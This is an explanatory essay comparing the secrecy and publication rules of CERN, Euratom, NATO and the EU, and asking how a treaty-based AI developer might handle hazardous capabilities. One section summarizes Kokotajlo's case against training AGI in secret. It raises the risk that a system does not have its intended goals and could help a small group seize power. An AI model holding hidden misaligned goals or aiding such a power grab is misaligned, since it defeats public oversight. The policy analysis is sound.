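# Openness and secrecy in treaty-based technical organizations

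## What a treaty organization is and how governments classify information

A treaty organization is a body that states create by agreement, with its own legal personality, a governing council and a staff. Some of these bodies do technical work in the open. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, must publish its results and may not do military work. Others, such as NATO (the North Atlantic military alliance) and Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), handle classified information, meaning information that an authority has marked as needing protection from disclosure.

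A treaty-based AI developer is a proposed organization that several governments would found and oversee, and that would train advanced AI systems itself or through contractors. It would have trouble with both openness and secrecy. Sooner or later it would probably build a system with a hazardous capability, meaning an ability, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks or helping with biological weapons, that could cause grave harm if widely available. It could not sensibly publish such a system, but keeping it secret would take background checks, counter-intelligence and criminal law, which are state functions. The developer would therefore need a way to keep hazardous capabilities secret without letting one member's security services control it.

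### Council, director and staff

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, defined international organizations in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011). Under that definition, an international organization rests on a treaty or another instrument under international law and has its own international legal personality. In practice, the organization itself, not its members, signs contracts, owns property and goes to court. The commission's commentary, reproduced in *Progetto di articoli sulla responsabilita internazionale delle organizzazioni internazionali* (2011), explains that organizations lack the general competence of states and have only the specific functions their members gave them. An organization that wants to classify documents or vet its staff therefore needs some basis for doing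 so in its treaty or in rules its members adopt under the treaty.

CERN has the usual structure. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), in force since September 1954, provides for a Council that governs and a Director-General who runs the laboratory with a staff. Each member state sends up to two delegates to the Council and has one vote, however much it contributes. Contributions rise with national income, and a state that falls too far behind on its payments loses its vote.

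Ordinary business requires a simple majority of the states voting, and the budget requires two-thirds of them. Appointing or dismissing the Director-General requires two-thirds of all members, present or not, and admitting a new state requires unanimity. An AI developer's council would have to choose one of these thresholds for decisions to publish or withhold results. Requiring unanimity to publish would let any one member keep results secret permanently, while requiring it to withhold them would let any one member force their release.

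The Director-General and staff owe their duties to the organization alone. They may not seek or take instructions from any government, and each member state promises not to try to influence them. If a state breaks that promise, the remedies are slow. Members can take a dispute over the convention to the International Court of Justice, or two-thirds of them can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations.

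Where the founders put a rule also affects how long it lasts. Any amendment to the CERN convention needs written acceptance from every member. The rules that EU governments follow for shared secrets are much easier to change, because ministers set them by decision. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013) followed earlier decisions of 2001 and 2011, and the ministers amended it within seven months. That flexibility suits security rules, which have to keep up with new threats, but not a promise of openness that is supposed to survive a change of governments.

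### What immunity covers and where it stops

States also grant their organizations immunities, so that no single government can pressure them through its courts or police. CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) grants a typical set, and came into force on 22 February 2007, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for it. No public official may enter CERN's premises without the Director-General's consent, though officials may assume consent in a fire or similar disaster. CERN's archives and documents are inviolable in any form, wherever they are and whoever holds them. Governments may not seize its property, and nobody may sue CERN's officials over what they did within their duties, even after they leave.

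Under terms like these, a trained AI model on the organization's own computers would seem fairly safe from the host state, the country where an organization's offices, laboratories or computers are located. The protocol's drafters did not have AI in mind, but the wording is broad enough to cover a model file, which is both a document in some form and an asset.

Under Article 15, nothing in the protocol limits a state's right to take precautionary measures in the interest of its own security. The state should first approach the organization and agree on the measures, "except where this is not practicable", and the organization must cooperate so that its activities do not harm the state's security. If the protocol conflicts with a separate agreement between CERN and a state that hosts its installations, the separate agreement takes precedence. These terms are tolerable for a particle laboratory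 because it has little on its premises that a government would want to take. If a laboratory held cyberattack tools, however, a host state could describe almost anything it did there as a precaution.

Even a scrupulous host state would have to do much of the organization's security work. CERN has no criminal courts and no power of arrest. It must help national authorities administer justice, and it may not shelter a wanted person. The Director-General must waive an official's immunity when it would obstruct justice, provided the waiver does not defeat the purpose of the immunity. If an engineer at an AI developer with the same rules copied a model and sold it, the organization could dismiss the engineer and waive their immunity. Prosecution would then depend on whether a state's police acted and whether its criminal law covered the theft of an international body's secrets.

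CERN's members have agreed to make it easier to exchange scientific and technical information with the organization, but each may withhold information if it considers sharing it contrary to its security.

### Grades and clearances

Governments sort secrets by the harm that disclosure could do. The Council of the European Union uses four grades, close to those of most European states:

- restricted, where disclosure could be disadvantageous to the interests of the Union or a member state;
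- confidential, where it could harm their essential interests;
- secret, where it could seriously harm those interests;
- top secret, where the damage could be exceptionally grave.

The Union grades information only by the harm that disclosure could do to its own interests or those of its members, and harm to a single member is enough to justify a grade. This test suits diplomacy and defence. It suits a recipe for a pathogen less well, because most of the possible victims may live in countries that never signed the treaty. The founders of an AI developer might also want to classify information that could harm the public anywhere.

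A document without a secrecy grade is not necessarily public. NATO marks some papers "NATO UNCLASSIFIED" and allows access only to people and bodies that need them for official NATO purposes. Removing a secrecy marking and publishing a document are separate decisions, so an organization with a duty to publish must do more than remove the marking.

A security clearance is a formal finding, after a background check, that a person may be given classified information up to a stated grade. Under the EU rules, people need a clearance to see information graded confidential or higher. The organization cannot do the background checks because governments hold the police records and security files. Each member state therefore has a national security authority, which clears its nationals and protects shared secrets on its territory.

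An EU official seeking access to classified information first fills in a personal questionnaire. The Council's secretariat sends it to the national security authority of the official's own country, which investigates under that country's law. The investigation covers at least the last five years for confidential and secret information, and normally the last ten for top secret. It looks for espionage, criminal convictions, dishonesty, and anything that might expose the official to blackmail or foreign pressure. If the authority reports that it knows nothing adverse, the secretariat may authorize access up to a set grade and until a set date. If the authority gives no such assurance, the official can ask for a hearing and the secretariat can ask the authority to explain. If the authority confirms its finding, the secretariat must refuse access.

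On paper, the organization decides who sees its secrets, but a person's country of nationality can veto their access. If an AI developer copied this arrangement, each member government could keep its own citizens out of hazardous work, but not the citizens of other members. The developer would also have to trust every member's security checks, including those of the member with the weakest security service.

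Hiring contractors involves another national authority, because under the EU rules a firm that handles confidential or secret material on its own premises needs a clearance from the country where it is registered. The rules also prohibit contracts that involve top secret information. That prohibition would seriously constrain an AI developer that trained its models through private companies, because it would have to keep its most sensitive material in-house or classify it lower than it should.

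### Need-to-know and originator control

Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a clearance may see only the classified information that his or her work requires. The UK Government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020) applies the rule even to the lowest grade, which an organization should share no more widely than it needs to do its business efficiently. The US Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing* tells staff that neither rank nor level of clearance is enough to get them a NATO document, and that they must check that a colleague is entitled to a document before passing it on.

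Originator control is the rule that whoever created or supplied information decides how it may be used, passed on or declassified.

State A's intelligence service learns that a criminal group plans to steal a model from a treaty-based AI developer. The service writes a report, grades it secret and gives it to the developer's security office, marked for that office only. State B, another member, hears about the report and asks for a copy. B's officials have the right clearances and a good claim to need-to-know, because one of the data centres in the report is on B's territory. The developer still cannot hand over the report without A's permission. A may refuse, or may offer a version that leaves out how it learned of the plan. If the developer later wants to tell the public about the plot, it has to ask A again.

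Under EU rules, nobody may lower a classified document's grade, declassify it or remove its markings without the originator's prior written consent. Before the Council of the European Union sends a document it did not originate to a state outside the Union, it has its secretariat obtain the originator's written consent. If nobody can identify the originator, the Council takes over that role.

The argument for the rule is that A would never have sent the report without it. But the rule can cause disputes when an organization mixes supplied secrets into its own work. For example, the developer's engineers might use A's report to find a flaw in their own network and then write a paper about the flaw. A may claim that the paper rests on its secret and so needs its consent, while the engineers may reply that they did the research. If the founders have not settled who counts as the originator of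 mixed work, a member that supplies many secrets could end up with a say over much of what the organization produces.

### What an AI developer would hold

It is tempting to ask whether such a developer should be open or secret, as if it held one thing. It would hold at least five:

- Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them, and has enough computing power, can run it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive from an ordinary shop.
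- Training methods, meaning the choice of data, the algorithms and the settings of the training run. A thief who has only the method must still pay for the computing. On the other hand, a method can leave the building in someone's head.
- Results of dangerous-capability tests. "The model can help a novice make a known toxin" is a warning that the public might well want. The full transcript of the test could be a set of instructions.
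- Security details, such as network plans, guard routines and flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Outsiders lose little when these stay secret, apart from inspectors who need to judge whether the security is any good.
- Scientific findings, from new mathematics or medicine to discoveries about how AI models work and how to make them safer.

The developer could publish or withhold each of these separately, as AI companies already do. Some release a model's weights but not its training data, while others keep the weights secret and publish summaries of their safety tests. A treaty could likewise require scientific findings to be published and give model weights a strict classification grade.

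The separation is not perfect. Under the EU rules, a collection of documents may need a higher classification than any document in it, and the same is true of research. Ten harmless papers on training might together let a competent reader rebuild a method that the developer meant to withhold. Someone has to review the papers together as well as individually, and it matters who employs that person.

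There are four competing views on how to decide what is published and what is kept secret. The first follows CERN, whose founders made publication a treaty duty. An AI developer's founders could do the same but exempt work too dangerous to publish. Under the second, based on Euratom, the organization would assign security grades to its own research results on a scale its members have agreed. The third follows NATO, whose members pool national secrets under common security rules while each government keeps a say over what it supplied. The fourth would leave most of the research open and put the hazardous part in a closed tier with separate staff, premises and rules.

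## CERN and the case for a duty to publish

The model for an open AI developer is Article II(1) of the CERN convention. Its two sentences define the laboratory's purpose, bar it from military work and require it to publish. They leave out much that a reader might expect them to cover.

### What Article II requires

The first sentence gives CERN the task of helping European states work together on nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and on closely connected subjects. Fundamental research means finding out how nature works, with no product in view. The next paragraph confines CERN to laboratories for research on high-energy particles and to related cooperation, such as theoretical work and the exchange of scientists. The treaty would give a Director-General no basis for building a nuclear power station in Geneva.

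The second sentence begins by saying that CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements". In English, the test seems to be who wants the work done. Building a radiation detector is work for a military requirement if an army orders it, but not if physicists build the same detector to look for a particle. The French text, which CERN's founders made equally authoritative, refers instead to the purpose of the work. John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, translates it as "refrains from any activity for military purposes" in a collection by Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, and suggests that the French may be clearer. Under either wording, CERN is responsible for its own work but not for what an army later does with a published result.

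The CERN convention requires that the results of CERN's experimental and theoretical work be "published or otherwise made generally available". Publication in a journal or a public database would satisfy this requirement, but a report sent only to member governments presumably would not. The provision has no security exception and does not let the Council suspend the duty. It also sets no deadline, so slow publication would not clearly be a breach.

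The members have never changed this wording, although they rewrote much of the rest of Article II in amendments that took effect in 1971. Changing it would be slow, because members must have at least three months' notice before the Council discusses a proposal. As with any amendment, all of them must then accept it, so even one small member could block a change that all the others wanted. The drawback is that if CERN found something dangerous, it could not lawfully withhold it except by interpreting "results" narrowly or delaying publication.

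### What falls outside the duty

Article II binds CERN but not its member states. A member government may use a CERN paper in a secret weapons programme without having to give the laboratory any information in return, because members may withhold information on security grounds.

Much inside the laboratory is also confidential. CERN's code of conduct obliges the people who work there to safeguard confidential information and protect personal data. Under CERN's *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020), staff should not make an invention public until the laboratory has decided whether to patent it, and the inventor should hear within four weeks. Discussions of patentable work take place under non-disclosure agreements. When a company pays CERN for research, CERN keeps the right to publish the scientific results but may delay publication for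 a reasonable time so that someone can file for protection first. CERN's policy on spin-off companies (2018) even allows a company an exclusive licence, but only for a specific field and a limited time.

CERN does have secrets, of the kind that any employer or business partner has. None requires a government to run background checks on physicists, which is the difference that matters for an AI developer.

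### How CERN applies the clause today

The treaty sets the principle, and CERN's management decides how to apply it. The open science policy approved by the Director-General (CERN, 2022) requires immediate public access to all of CERN's scientific publications, normally under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. CERN releases software as open source "wherever possible" and shares hardware designs under open licences. The experiments have also committed to making their data public. For the Large Hadron Collider, its largest accelerator, CERN describes releases at different times and levels of detail. Management expects to review the policy about every two years. An AI developer bound by the same treaty clause would have similar room to decide what counts as a result and when it is ready to publish.

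CERN's ban on military work takes more policing than its duty to publish. According to Ellis, about 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries carry out most of the projects at CERN. Agreements with non-member countries limit the use of joint results to non-military purposes, and agreements for individual projects include similar terms. Ellis concedes that CERN can hardly monitor whether every visitor complies.

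CERN can choose its partners, however. Ellis once accompanied a Director-General to a foreign research group that was hoping to collaborate. While Ellis was briefly out of the room, the hosts mentioned their work on military lasers, which ended the discussion. CERN dropped another would-be partner after finding that it worked on ballistic missiles. Some institutes do both civilian and military research, with a fence across the campus, and CERN works only with the people on the civilian side.

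The two halves of Article II's second sentence conflict in practice, because CERN can keep its technology out of weapons only while it controls who has it. CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* notes that a contract can prohibit military use of a technology but publication cannot. CERN's *Policy on Software Dissemination* (2017) says that the owner of open-source software cannot decide what others do with it, so the clause against military use "cannot be enforced". CERN nevertheless prefers open source for most of its software, in effect accepting that armies may use its code so that everyone else can use it too.

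Losing control over how published software is used matters little when the software tracks particles. It would matter much more to a developer that published model weights, because an army that downloads the weights can ignore the licence.

CERN has also extended the military ban to AI. The last of its nine general principles for the use of AI limits any use at CERN to non-military purposes. The principles apply to staff and to anyone else using CERN's computing facilities, and they cover AI systems that CERN bought, built or found embedded in a device. They govern use at CERN, so they would not cover the use elsewhere of a model that CERN published. CERN's AI strategy for 2026 to 2030 favours open-source release of software and datasets "while protecting critical assets and data". It also favours partnerships that strengthen the members' technological competitiveness and sovereignty, an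 aim that could one day conflict with making everything available to everyone.

### Why the founders wanted an open laboratory

In 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a regional European laboratory at a UNESCO meeting in Florence. The historian Krige (2004) argues in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* that the laboratory served American scientific and foreign policy aims as well as the revival of European physics. His proposal reassured European scientists and governments that the United States would not try to undermine their efforts to build up nuclear research.

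Rabi avoided giving official support to the research reactor that some Europeans were then planning, although Brookhaven, the American laboratory on Long Island, had had a reactor from the start. Krige, in *Isidor I Rabi and CERN*, suggests that Rabi's main motive was to include West Germany, and that he wanted to place the new centre within the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe. The aim of including West Germany would explain his caution about the reactor. A reactor makes plutonium, which can go into a bomb, and the western Allies still restricted German nuclear work. German physicists could join an accelerator laboratory without bringing their country any closer to a weapon.

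Others have disputed how much credit Rabi deserves. Schopper (2005), a former Director-General of CERN, objected in *Cern's Early History Revisited* that Rabi's declaration essentially summed up earlier European efforts. In *Blazing the Trail to CERN, 1949-54*, a review of the laboratory's official history, Westfall likewise describes several independent initiatives, including an influential one by the French science administrator Raoul Dautry. Krige (2005), in *Cern's Early History Revisited*, agreed that many people launched CERN but maintained that Rabi had a foreign policy agenda. According to Blackwell's synopsis of his later book, Krige calls the wider American effort "consensual hegemony" because influential Europeans who shared American values willingly took part.

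Krige's account explains the choice of field and members better than it explains the exact wording of Article II, though the wording suits the purpose. Ellis writes that CERN's founders brought together scientists from countries that had recently been at war. If the laboratory did no military work and published its findings, a French or British minister had less reason to worry about what the Germans were learning there.

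Openness also suited the United States, which could read everything CERN published without joining or paying, and could see what Europe's nuclear physicists were doing. A powerful outsider might likewise tolerate an open AI developer more readily than a secret one, but it would also be best placed to exploit what the developer published.

### Bohr's open letter

In June 1950 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the general case for openness between states in an open letter to the United Nations. Bohr had advised the wartime bomb project, and in 1944 he had tried and failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about atomic energy before the bomb was ready.

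Bohr argued that if states hide what they are doing, each has to plan for the worst that the others might be building. An agreement to control atomic weapons then gives little comfort, because nobody can tell whether the others are keeping it. If countries give one another free access to information, including about their science and industry, preparing an attack unseen becomes much harder, and governments have some grounds for trust. Bohr knew that states would give up advantages by opening themselves, but he thought the gain in common security was worth more.

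A state that opened its files while its rival kept its own shut would be worse off, and in 1950 nobody had a convincing plan for opening the Soviet Union. The Korean War began later that month, and no great power took up the proposal.

CERN's founders needed much less trust. They opened one shared laboratory and left each member's own secrets alone, so no member had to trust a rival's whole government. It is harder to say how much trust such a laboratory creates beyond its own work. In the collection by Altmann and colleagues, Alexander Glazov of DESY, a German national research centre in Hamburg, credits physicists with helping to end the Cold War. He cites Mikhail Gorbachev's telephone call to the exiled physicist Andrei Sakharov, which he thinks would not have happened without Gorbachev's scientific advisers. He may be right about the call, but it is weak evidence that physicists helped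 end the Cold War, and weaker evidence about the effect of publishing research.

### The advantages of having no secrets

For an international laboratory, though, the argument doesn't depend on such large claims. It can rest on what happens inside the building.

If a laboratory shared by ten states holds valuable secrets, the host state's counter-intelligence officers have a good reason to be on the premises, because thieves would go there. The other members can't easily tell whether those officers are guarding the secrets or copying them. Asking to send inspectors won't settle the question, because the host can reasonably answer that those inspectors have no need to know.

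Now suppose the laboratory must publish everything it finds. The officers have little to guard and no good excuse for staying. B's scientists can work in any room. If A locks a door, the lock itself is grounds for a complaint to the Council, so B doesn't have to prove what is behind it. Each member can check the others using the scientists it already has there.

A duty to publish also makes security clearances unnecessary. A government cannot keep its nationals out of a project by failing them in a background check, and an intelligence service cannot delay a paper by claiming that it draws on a secret the service supplied. A spy who steals a result gets, at most, access to it before it is published.

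CERN's record gives this some support. Ellis credits its distance from military research with letting it host teams from India and Pakistan, Iran and the United States, Israel and Palestine, and, until recently, Russia and Ukraine. A laboratory that does classified work probably could not do the same.

But a duty to publish protects access to results much more than it protects participation in the work. At the end of 2023 the CERN Council decided not to renew its cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes when they expired in 2024. Altmann and colleagues object that CERN had excluded a country's scientists only once before, when it shut out Serbia and Montenegro in 1993 under a mandatory decision of the UN Security Council. CERN did keep up a restricted cooperation with JINR, an international institute at Dubna in Russia. Physicists at the excluded institutes can still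 read CERN's papers, but they have lost their place in the experiments. Members' ability to check on one another depends on that kind of participation.

### The case against training AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to AI in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he expects whoever builds one to hide it for some months. He estimates that leading capabilities already exist for three to nine months before they are announced. He thinks the leaders of an AGI project would try to extend that delay for fear of a public backlash and a faster race with competitors.

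During those months, he argues, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They could ask outside experts, but they would ask few because each one might leak information.

Kokotajlo sees two ways for this to end badly. The group may wrongly believe that its system has the goals it intended, and find out too late. Or the system may work as intended, leaving a handful of people in control of something that could help them take over a government. He doubts that good intentions would be enough. People who had made reckless decisions along the way might cling to power to avoid standing trial.

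He used to believe the opposite, that announcing progress would make rivals race harder and cut corners on safety. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can either way, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. His precedent is the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

He does not want developers to release the weights. He proposes that the public should know what the newest systems can do and be able to criticize the decisions about them, including what goals and constraints to give them, while terrorists still can't get the weights. Once its systems passed an agreed level, a company would:

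- publish its best internal scores on every capability measure of interest;
- give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it is still using internally;
- publish and update a safety case, meaning a reasoned explanation of why it does not think it is endangering the public;
- let its employees criticize that safety case in public without asking permission.

Kokotajlo guesses that this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into checking safety cases, looking for misalignment and doing related research. At least some increase is hard to dispute, since outsiders can't find flaws in a safety case they haven't seen.

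He wrote for private companies and the American government, but the argument is if anything stronger for a treaty organization, because most of the people denied information would be its own members. A delegate from a small country can't vote sensibly on whether to continue a training run if only the host state's officials know what the last one produced. Publishing the scores and the safety case would give all the delegates the same information without requiring clearances.

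Kokotajlo's compromise gives up much of the benefit of having no secrets. A developer that publishes everything except the weights still needs vetted staff, strong computer security and somebody watching for spies, which brings back the locked room with A's officers outside it. The Manhattan Project is also an awkward precedent for him. Soviet spies brought out details of the bomb's design as well as news that the project existed, which suggests the weights would be hard to protect. Thieves could also target the ten thousand outside accounts, some of which would let them use a hazardous capability without the weights. Kokotajlo relies on heavy monitoring to address that risk, and acknowledges that his plan would let some bad actors learn some things sooner.

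He is also less sure than the title suggests. He says he is not confident in the overall argument, and even less confident in any particular set of policies. The argument depends mostly on the claim that rivals would race just as hard anyway. If he is wrong about that, publishing capability scores could speed up the race he wants governments to slow down.

A duty to publish training methods could widen the gap between a member with huge data centres and one with none, because a method is most useful to whoever has the most computing power. This is much less of a problem at CERN, because few members have a military or commercial use for a new particle.

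### Was particle physics simply an easy field?

The main objection is that CERN could safely publish because its founders picked a subject with little military use. The history supports this objection. Rabi avoided the reactor, and the convention confines CERN to a narrow list of activities. When governments later set up bodies closer to industry and defence, such as the European Space Agency and the fusion project ITER, they qualified their promises of openness.

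Defenders of the CERN model can reply that the field looked less harmless at the time. Physicists had gone from discovering nuclear fission to exploding a bomb in less than seven years. The governments that signed the convention called its subject "nuclear research" and reserved the right to withhold their own information. They still promised to publish whatever CERN found, before knowing what that would be.

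Some institutions in dangerous fields with obvious military uses have also renounced military work. In Germany, a commitment by a university or research institute to work only for civilian and peaceful purposes is called a civil clause. Altmann and colleagues trace the first to the Technical University of Berlin in 1946, where the occupying powers banned military research because the university had helped to develop the V2 rocket. The second came in 1956 at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, under Allied pressure. But a civil clause does not by itself require anyone to publish, so these cases support only the part of Article II that rules out military work.

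The better reply is that CERN's founders chose its field so that they could be open. An AI developer's founders could likewise limit it to, for example, safety research or models for particular sciences. That would work for an institute that studies AI, but not for a developer meant to train the most capable general systems. An accelerator produces little besides data about particles. The same model weights, however, can help one user with a proof and another with a cyberattack, so a treaty couldn't separate the two uses by listing permitted subjects.

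The objection therefore defeats a duty to publish everything, including model weights. It is much weaker against a duty to publish capability scores, safety cases and most scientific findings, since few of those would help an attacker much. The exceptions would need to be narrow, and someone who does not benefit from the secrecy would have to decide on them.

### Civil clauses under pressure

Recent disputes over civil clauses show how such promises come under pressure when governments want to rearm. According to the collection by Altmann and colleagues, more than 70 German universities and research institutions have a civil clause. In January 2024 the European Commission called for a special effort to promote dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications. Two months later the German research ministry proposed closer cooperation between civilian and military institutes.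 Germany's governing parties have since promised to promote AI and other technologies for the armed forces.

DESY's guiding principles commit it to peaceful, civilian goals. In June 2024 its directors opened a discussion about whether that restriction was still appropriate, and opponents soon started a petition. Glazov argues that military work would force the laboratory to restrict access and would put off foreign partners who pay for its machines. He notes that Russia had contributed about 27 per cent of the construction costs of the European XFEL, a large X-ray laser that DESY operates. He also argues that military work would make the laboratory, which is in the middle of Hamburg, a target for hackers and, in a war, even for missiles. He would put any necessary military research in separate facilities away from cities.

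Glazov and his fellow contributors are campaigning against military research and give its advocates little space, though a government that fears invasion has a serious reason to want help from its best laboratories. Their account still shows how easily politicians can undo a promise that isn't in a treaty. Bavaria passed a law in 2024 that pushes its universities to cooperate with the army and bans civil clauses. In Flanders, ministerial guidelines of 2018 were enough to end a long-standing bar on public funding for military research at civilian institutions. Article II is part of a treaty, so no single parliament or minister can undo it.

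The joint committee on security-relevant research of Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences considers civil clauses too narrow for dual-use risks, and notes that some may conflict with the constitutional freedom of research. A civil clause classifies research by its purpose or by who wants it, but the result may be dangerous regardless of who paid for it or how peaceful their aims were. For example, a civilian team could train a model to design vaccines and find that it also designs pathogens. If the team worked under a treaty with only CERN's two rules, it would not have broken the ban on military work and would have to publish.

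## Euratom and the case for an organization that classifies its own results

Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom treaty in Rome in March 1957 to build up a nuclear power industry together. They promised to share the organization's research among themselves. Because research on reactors and their fuel may well produce something useful to a bomb-maker, they also set up a procedure for suspending that promise when a result was dangerous.

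Two bodies run the procedure. The Commission is Euratom's executive and manages its research, while the Council consists of ministers from the member governments.

### A duty to share with members

Euratom does not have CERN's duty to publish. Article 11 of the treaty, in the text kept by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), requires the Commission to publish its research programmes and regular reports on their progress. Articles 12 and 13 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) cover the results themselves and are about sharing them with members.

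Under Article 12, member states, and people and firms doing nuclear work in them, have a right to a paid, non-exclusive licence on any patent that Euratom owns if they can make effective use of it. The Commission must also supply whatever information they need to use the invention. If they and the Commission cannot agree on terms, they can ask the Court of Justice to set the terms. Under Article 13, the Commission must pass on everything else that Euratom learns to the same states, people and firms, but may require them to treat it as confidential.

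Mathijsen, then a legal adviser at Euratom, thought it obvious that the members should have the results of research they had paid for (*Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom*, c. 1961). An AI developer's members might feel the same way about a training method. They could share it with their own companies under Article 13 terms without giving it to the rest of the world, although it would probably not stay secret for long if several hundred companies knew it.

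### How a result gets its grade

Article 24 applies to information that Euratom gains from its own research programme, if disclosing it is liable to harm the defence interests of one or more member states. The purpose of the research is irrelevant, so the article could cover a vaccine team's discovery of a way to design pathogens. A tool for robbing banks would not obviously qualify, however much damage it could do, because the harm has to be to a member's defence interests.

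The procedure has five steps:

1. The Commission decides that disclosure could harm a member's defence interests and gives the information a provisional grade.
2. It immediately sends the information to all the member states, which must protect it at that grade.
3. Within three months, each state tells the Commission whether it wants to keep the grade, change it or declassify the information.
4. At the end of the three months, the highest grade that any state has requested applies.
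5. The Council may change the grade or declassify the information at any time after that, if the Commission or a member asks, but only unanimously.

Suppose that in 1960 a Euratom laboratory finds a cheaper way to separate isotopes, a step in making both reactor fuel and bombs. The Commission grades the method confidential. Four of the six members want to declassify it, Belgium accepts the confidential grade, and France asks for it to be graded secret. After three months the method is graded secret. Ten years later the technique is in foreign textbooks and five members want to release Euratom's version, but it stays secret until France agrees.

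While a security grade is in force, the duties to share under Articles 12 and 13 do not apply, though member governments keep their access. Each government can still require the Commission to license a classified invention for its own needs or for a firm on its territory. The Commission may give classified results directly to a joint undertaking, an enterprise set up by the Council under the treaty. Other firms can get these results only through the government of the country where they operate. Classification keeps results from the public and lets each government decide which of its firms may see them.

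This is very different from originator control, under which a state that supplies a secret can keep it from other members. In Euratom nobody can keep a classified research result from a member government, so a small country sees the same results as a large one. The drawback is that the Commission must send the most dangerous results to every member government before anyone has settled their security grade. An AI developer with 27 members could hardly send each of them a copy of a hazardous model's weights. It could send a description of what the model can do, but a careful government might want to test the model before giving its view on the grade.

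Article 24 also gives members no right to start the procedure. If the Commission thinks a result is harmless, a worried government can only try to persuade it otherwise. Members have some influence beforehand, because the Commission must work with them on a list of the kinds of information that should normally be classified.

### Four grades and a Security Bureau

That list comes from the Euratom Council's *Regulation (Euratom) No 3* (1958), which the ministers adopted in July 1958, seven months after the treaty took effect. It sets out four grades, all based on harm to the defence interests of one or more members:

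- Eura – Restricted, where disclosure would affect those interests but the information needs less protection than the next grade gives;
- Eura – Confidential, where disclosure would be harmful;
- Eura – Secret, where the consequences would be serious;
- Eura – Top Secret, where they would be extremely serious.

The ministers wrote that gradings should apply "only to the extent strictly necessary", but they also required a document about research or production based on a classified document to take the same grade as the original. Mixed work is therefore classified. Under the same rule, if an AI developer classified a training method and its engineers used it to build a medical model, their report on the model would also be classified.

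The Commission's Security Bureau coordinates the system and supervises it inside Euratom's own institutions. It can have national authorities check how well organizations in the member states protect Euratom's secrets or, if it thinks it necessary, carry out the check itself together with those authorities. Nobody may copy a top secret research result without the Bureau's consent. When someone suspects a leak of anything graded confidential or higher, the Bureau or the national security body has to establish the facts. These were considerable powers for an international office in 1958, though the Bureau may have had trouble detecting a national authority's own lapses because it had to inspect alongside that authority.

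The physical security rules are designed for paper. Top secret documents belong in a cabinet with a triple combination lock, and staff must change the combination at least every six months. A courier taking them abroad must travel with a second person. Officials on mission may not leave classified papers in a hotel safe or a car. Where a rule doesn't fit the material, a security officer must arrange equivalent protection. The regulation could therefore cover model weights in principle, but it does not specify what equivalent protection would mean for a file that hundreds of engineers use every day.

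### Patents, and who pays for secrecy

Euratom also learns of many dangerous discoveries by private inventors, because governments must tell the Commission about patent applications on nuclear subjects. They must hand over the contents of specifically nuclear applications within 18 months of filing, even if the applicant objects. Under Article 25, a government that passes on an application should say whether it needs a security grade and estimate for how long. That government sets the grade, and the Commission and the other members must protect the application at that grade unless the Council unanimously changes it. Article 24 has no provision for a time estimate, so research results can stay secret without anyone having said for how long.

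States could also have used classification to keep foreign competitors out of a market. Article 26 guards against this inside Euratom, because a state that has had an invention classified may not stop the inventor from filing for a patent in the other member states. If the invention is covered by an Article 24 grade, filing outside the member states requires every member's consent, though a member that does not respond within six months counts as consenting.

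Under Article 27, an applicant who loses money because of classification can claim compensation under national law from the state that requested it. If several states have had the grade raised or extended, or blocked filing abroad, they share the liability. A defence ministry that wants to classify a company's invention therefore has a reason to consider whether secrecy is worth the compensation. Under Article 28, Euratom itself must pay for the damage if an unpublished application or a classified patent leaks or is misused because a government passed it to the Commission.

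Euratom cannot claim compensation for itself, so a member that has one of Euratom's own results classified pays almost nothing directly for the lost use of that research. An AI developer would produce most of its secrets in-house, so a rule like Article 27 would put very little financial restraint on its members. The developer's founders could add some, for example by charging a member the cost of keeping a result secret after the first year.

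### Clearances and prosecutions

Regulation No 3 divides the decision on an official's security clearance between the Bureau and a member state. The official's own country does the background check under its own rules, using personal details that cover the previous ten years. Other member states where the official has lived or has connections send what they know. The home country then tells the Bureau whether it objects. The Bureau must refuse clearance if the home country objects, and may refuse for a serious reason even if it doesn't.

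Unlike the Council of the European Union's newer procedure, Regulation No 3 gives the official no right to a hearing. If doubts arise after the official has started work, the home country reviews its opinion, and the Bureau must suspend the clearance if that country says so. Euratom's security officers need clearance in the same way, so a government can remove one of its nationals from the job of enforcing the rules.

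This veto matters more when one nationality dominates the staff. If half of an AI developer's best engineers came from one country, that country could cripple a project by withdrawing their clearances, even without a vote on the council. Under the regulation, staff from non-member countries are screened by the member state where they live, which for an AI developer would usually be the host state. A laboratory that recruited worldwide would therefore give its host a veto over many foreigners as well as over the host's own citizens.

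The treaty is more helpful on leaks. Article 194 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* imposes a duty of secrecy that continues after a person leaves the job. Each member must treat a breach as an offence under its own laws on state security or professional secrets, and must prosecute anyone within its jurisdiction who commits one if the Commission or a member concerned asks.

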